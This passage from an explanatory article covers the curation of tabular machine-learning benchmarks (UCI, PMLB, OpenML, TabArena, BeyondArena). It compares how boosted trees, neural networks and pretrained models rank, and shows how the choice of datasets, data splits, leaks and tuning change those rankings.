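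Checking whether the explanations are true is harder. UCI accepts data from many fields, and its curators can't be experts in all of them. Longjohn and colleagues suggest recruiting outside reviewers, as journals do, but say they don't know what would persuade enough people to take part. Ethical review has the same difficulty. In one survey they cite, five of 100 papers that introduced datasets about people mentioned an ethics board or its equivalent.

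A repository also cannot make researchers stop using a dataset. UCI added the corrected German Credit as a new entry, but the old one stayed in wide use. The R documentation page *South German Credit Data* cites another corrected entry from 2020, so UCI has at least three versions of the same 1,000 loans. Longjohn and colleagues recommend putting a clear warning on the original page when a dataset is withdrawn. This would help people who visit the page, but not those who load a copy through a software package.

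### PMLB and OpenML

Later curators tried to solve these problems by preparing more of the data themselves. In 2017, Randal Olson and colleagues released the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB), which put 165 classification datasets from UCI and other sources into one format. Every file has tab-separated columns, including one named "target", so a researcher can run one program on all of them without deciding which column to predict. This prevents the mistake that people made with the BUPA data, but it does not correct a wrong code table.

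OpenML standardised experiments as well as data files. An OpenML task combines a dataset, a target column and a fixed train/test split in machine-readable form, and users can upload their results. Teams that use the same task therefore test on the same cases, which UCI did not ensure. OpenML's best-known suite, OpenML-CC18, has 72 classification datasets, each with a ten-fold split.

*Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that this design left unsolved. Anyone can upload data to OpenML, and a higher version number means only that someone uploaded a dataset of the same name later. The creators of one influential benchmark consequently used datasets that other people had already altered, apparently thinking they were the originals. Uploaders can mark columns that an algorithm should ignore,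 but many haven't. For most datasets, the latest leaderboard entries are several years old.

### TabArena's admission rules

The TabArena benchmark relies on people to inspect each dataset. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They rejected duplicates, images and other data converted into tables, artificial data, datasets never published for a real prediction problem, and datasets with leaks or unsuitable licences. They also required between 500 and 250,000 training cases, which rules out Iris, and excluded data for which a random split would be wrong. Only the checks for duplicates and size could be automated.

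The table shows how many datasets from some of the earlier collections met these rules.

| Earlier collection | Datasets | Met TabArena's rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenML-CC18 | 72 | 9 |
| Grinsztajn and colleagues | 47 | 12 |
| TabZilla | 196 | 13 |
| Ye and colleagues | 300 | 39 |
| TabReD | 8 | 0 |

A dataset can be rejected for reasons other than poor quality. TabReD consists of industrial data that changes over time, chosen for its realism. TabArena excluded it because the benchmark's first version accepted only random splits.

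A 2026 extension, BeyondArena, removed that restriction. In *Beyond IID*, Purucker and colleagues (2026) kept 142 of 1,128 candidate datasets. Most of the rejected datasets were duplicates, didn't represent a real application, or didn't come from a prediction task. They split each remaining dataset to match how someone would use the predictions. An investigator looking for fraud in past transactions can test a classifier on a random sample of them, but a bank that wants to block fraud as it happens has to test on transactions later than the training data. Predictions for new hospitals or customers need a grouped split, which keeps each hospital's or customer's cases together.

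### The current ranking

TabArena compares three main families of method. Boosted tree methods, such as LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost, add small decision trees one at a time, with each tree correcting the errors of those before it. Neural networks such as RealMLP and TabM learn each dataset from scratch. Pretrained models have learned from many other tables, often artificial ones. They take the labelled training cases as input and predict the test cases without further training.

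The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. If methods A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A does better than B on a dataset is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss. The maintainers fix the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000.

In the first results, from 2025, CatBoost led when each method used only its best settings. When Erickson and colleagues combined several versions of each method with different settings, TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP ranked above CatBoost. A pretrained model, TabPFNv2, did best on the 33 datasets that were small enough for it.

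Pretrained models have since taken the lead. The next table gives selected results from the full leaderboard of 99 methods that Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) published in *TabAbax* at the end of October. All the ordinary methods except the random forest are tuned and combined in the way just described. "Avoidable error" is the percentage of a method's error that switching to the best method for each dataset would remove, averaged across datasets.

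| Method | Family | Place | Elo | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained | 1 | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Pretrained | 2 | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Pretrained | 4 | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 21 | 1,476 | 15.1% |
| TabM | Neural network | 24 | 1,422 | 16.2% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 25 | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 27 | 1,400 | 16.7% |
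| Random forest, default | Trees | | 1,000 | 28.0% |

By the formula, Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on about 96% of datasets, and RealMLP should beat it on about 59%. The pretrained models' lead is therefore much more certain than the ranking of neural networks against boosted trees. Kumo-Tabular's nine-point lead over LimiX-2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either rating, and LimiX-2 has less avoidable error. Similarly, CatBoost is rated below LightGBM but has less avoidable error.

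Results on a separate collection give some support to the overall pattern. *TabBioMed* (2026) compared methods on 94 biomedical datasets, and pretrained models were among the top five on 88 of them.

### How the choice of datasets changes the winner

BeyondArena has many more large datasets than TabArena, and it also includes data that needs grouped or time-based splits. Cheng and colleagues list results on both, so mean ranks can be compared on classification datasets alone. The TabArena figures below are calculated from their overall and regression tables.

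| Method | TabArena, 38 datasets (99 methods) | BeyondArena, 98 datasets (41 methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 7.3 | 8.5 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained) | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| RealMLP | 34.9 | 16.9 |
| LightGBM | 39.7 | 20.1 |
| CatBoost | 41.2 | 18.7 |

The ranks in the two columns aren't on the same scale, but the order of the methods can be compared. Kumo-Tabular leads on both collections. TabICLv2 is well ahead of RealMLP on TabArena and slightly behind it on BeyondArena, and the order of LightGBM and CatBoost also reverses. Extra tuning doesn't explain RealMLP's rise, because the BeyondArena team tried only 25 random combinations of settings for each ordinary method, compared with 200 in TabArena's first study. The different set of competitors could explain some of the change, since including a third algorithm can alter the order of two others.

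Purucker and colleagues found that the best pretrained model ranked worse on datasets with more than 100,000 training cases and on those with grouped splits. After they accounted for both, data that changes over time, large numbers of columns and categorical columns with many values made no significant difference. Those kinds of data had seemed difficult mainly because many of the datasets were large. The analysis used models available by June 2026. Pretrained models now hold the top 11 places in BeyondArena's classification ranking, and ten of them were not part of the analysis. But an overall ranking can't show whether they have caught up on large or grouped data.

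Splitting the same data differently can change how methods rank. Purucker and colleagues took two datasets that need grouped splits and divided them at random instead. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other, so about 25% and 20% of the pairs of methods switched order. They describe these datasets as examples, so the usual effect could be smaller. On another set of datasets, just leaving in the column that identifies each group reduced tau to 0.43.

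Leaks have similar effects. Tschalzev and colleagues counted six datasets in the benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues in which a column revealed the value to be predicted. Removing these columns made every method less accurate and often changed their ranking. Preparing the data sensibly could also change which method came first. On a dataset of New York taxi trips, for example, they added the difference between two dates as a column, which a practitioner would probably do right away.

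Curators also have to decide how much to tune each method, which can matter more than the data. Tschalzev and colleagues reran two methods on TabZilla's 36 hardest datasets, using the original study's train/test splits. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each method, choosing among them first with a single validation set and then with five-fold cross-validation. The table gives mean ranks among all the methods, including the original results.

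| Method | Original study | 100 settings, one validation set | 100 settings, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 10.79 | 6.09 | 2.10 |
| XGBoost | 5.56 | 4.13 | 1.77 |

With better tuning, the simple network outranked every method in the original study. The comparison favors the network, because the other methods kept their old scores and the cross-validated version averages the predictions of five networks. But it does show that the original baseline was too weak. At least five later papers compared their new methods only with TabZilla's published scores, and Tschalzev and colleagues point out that someone could have beaten those scores without inventing a new method.

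The original study had looked for properties of a dataset that predict whether neural networks or trees will do better. On the 36 datasets, the difference in performance between the two had a correlation of 0.73 with the ratio of rows to columns. Retuning reduced that correlation to −0.02. Advice about which method suits which data may therefore reflect how the researchers tuned the methods.

### Objections to curation

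Curators disagree about what makes a good dataset. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) rejects OpenML-CC18 partly because it has too many easy datasets. It also rejects the benchmark by Grinsztajn and colleagues, because its creators had removed complications such as classes of unequal size. The paper instead uses 19 datasets of its own choosing, 16 of which are also in OpenML-CC18. TabArena's curators publish their reasons for each decision so others can dispute them, but several of their rules depend on judgement. Only about half of the datasets selected for BeyondArena had more than one reviewer.

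Strict selection also leaves few datasets. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and kept 3,030 of 8,558 datasets from OpenML, Kaggle and UCI. They used a language model to identify the task and target column from each dataset's description, and fixed rules to remove duplicates and datasets of unsuitable size. They found that no family of methods was best everywhere, and that the ranks of methods varied widely when they used fewer than about 50 datasets, which is close to the 51 in TabArena.

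But 3,030 loosely checked datasets may be less informative than one would expect from so many. If the language model picks the wrong target column, the dataset tests methods on a task nobody intended. Jiang and colleagues tried to catch such errors by running four methods on every dataset and dropping datasets that seemed too easy or too hard. Three of the four were neural or pretrained models and one was LightGBM, so the scores of some of the methods being compared helped decide which datasets stayed in the collection.

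A more serious objection is that many benchmark organisers also develop the methods they rank. Of TabArena's four maintainers, two are affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops pretrained models for tables, and a third helped create RealMLP and TabICLv2. They declare these interests. Their leaderboard currently places two rivals' models above TabPFN-3.5, and their BeyondArena study reported that pretrained models, including their own, did badly on large and grouped data. These results are some evidence against favouritism, but they can't rule out subtler effects, such as knowing better how to configure one's own method. Much of the case for careful curation also comes from the curators, since Tschalzev and Purucker helped write both the critique of older benchmarks and the TabArena study.

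The risk is greater when outsiders can't inspect the benchmark. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) presents pretrained models from the company Neuralk and tests them on 124 OpenML datasets. The data is public, but Neuralk's selection, protocol and leaderboard are not, although appendices give details for rebuilding the tests. Neuralk's Seldon+ model ranks first in 11 of the 18 groups of datasets shown. One suite excludes datasets on which boosted trees already score close to the maximum. This sensibly avoids easy tasks, but it also removes datasets on which a rival family of models does very well.

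Pretraining contamination is a risk for tabular models too. *FlexTab* (2026) introduces a model pretrained on real tables and reports considerable overlap between those tables and TabArena's datasets. The model still did relatively worse on TabArena than on a benchmark with little overlap, so contamination doesn't automatically produce a high score. FlexTab's developers say the effect is difficult to estimate. Models pretrained only on artificial tables avoid this contamination.

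Finally, each new collection makes older results harder to use. A score on OpenML-CC18 can't be compared directly with one on TabArena, and an Elo rating depends on which other methods are rated. The pretrained model TabFM is rated 1,883 among 37 methods in *Thinking in Depth* (2026), 1,785 among 67 in its developers' report, *TabFM* (2026), and 1,781 among 99 in Cheng and colleagues' list. Its lead over another model, TabPFN-3, is about 155 points in both the smallest and largest of these groups, so differences between ratings are safer to compare than the ratings themselves.

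Erickson and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks often used the same name for datasets with different columns, preparation or even targets, so many of the comparisons researchers wanted to preserve by keeping the old datasets were already invalid. TabArena stores each method's predictions as well as its scores, so researchers can recalculate results with a different metric or a smaller selection of datasets. If the maintainers correct or replace a dataset, though, they will have to run every method on it again. They were still updating the leaderboard in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *TabArena* page.
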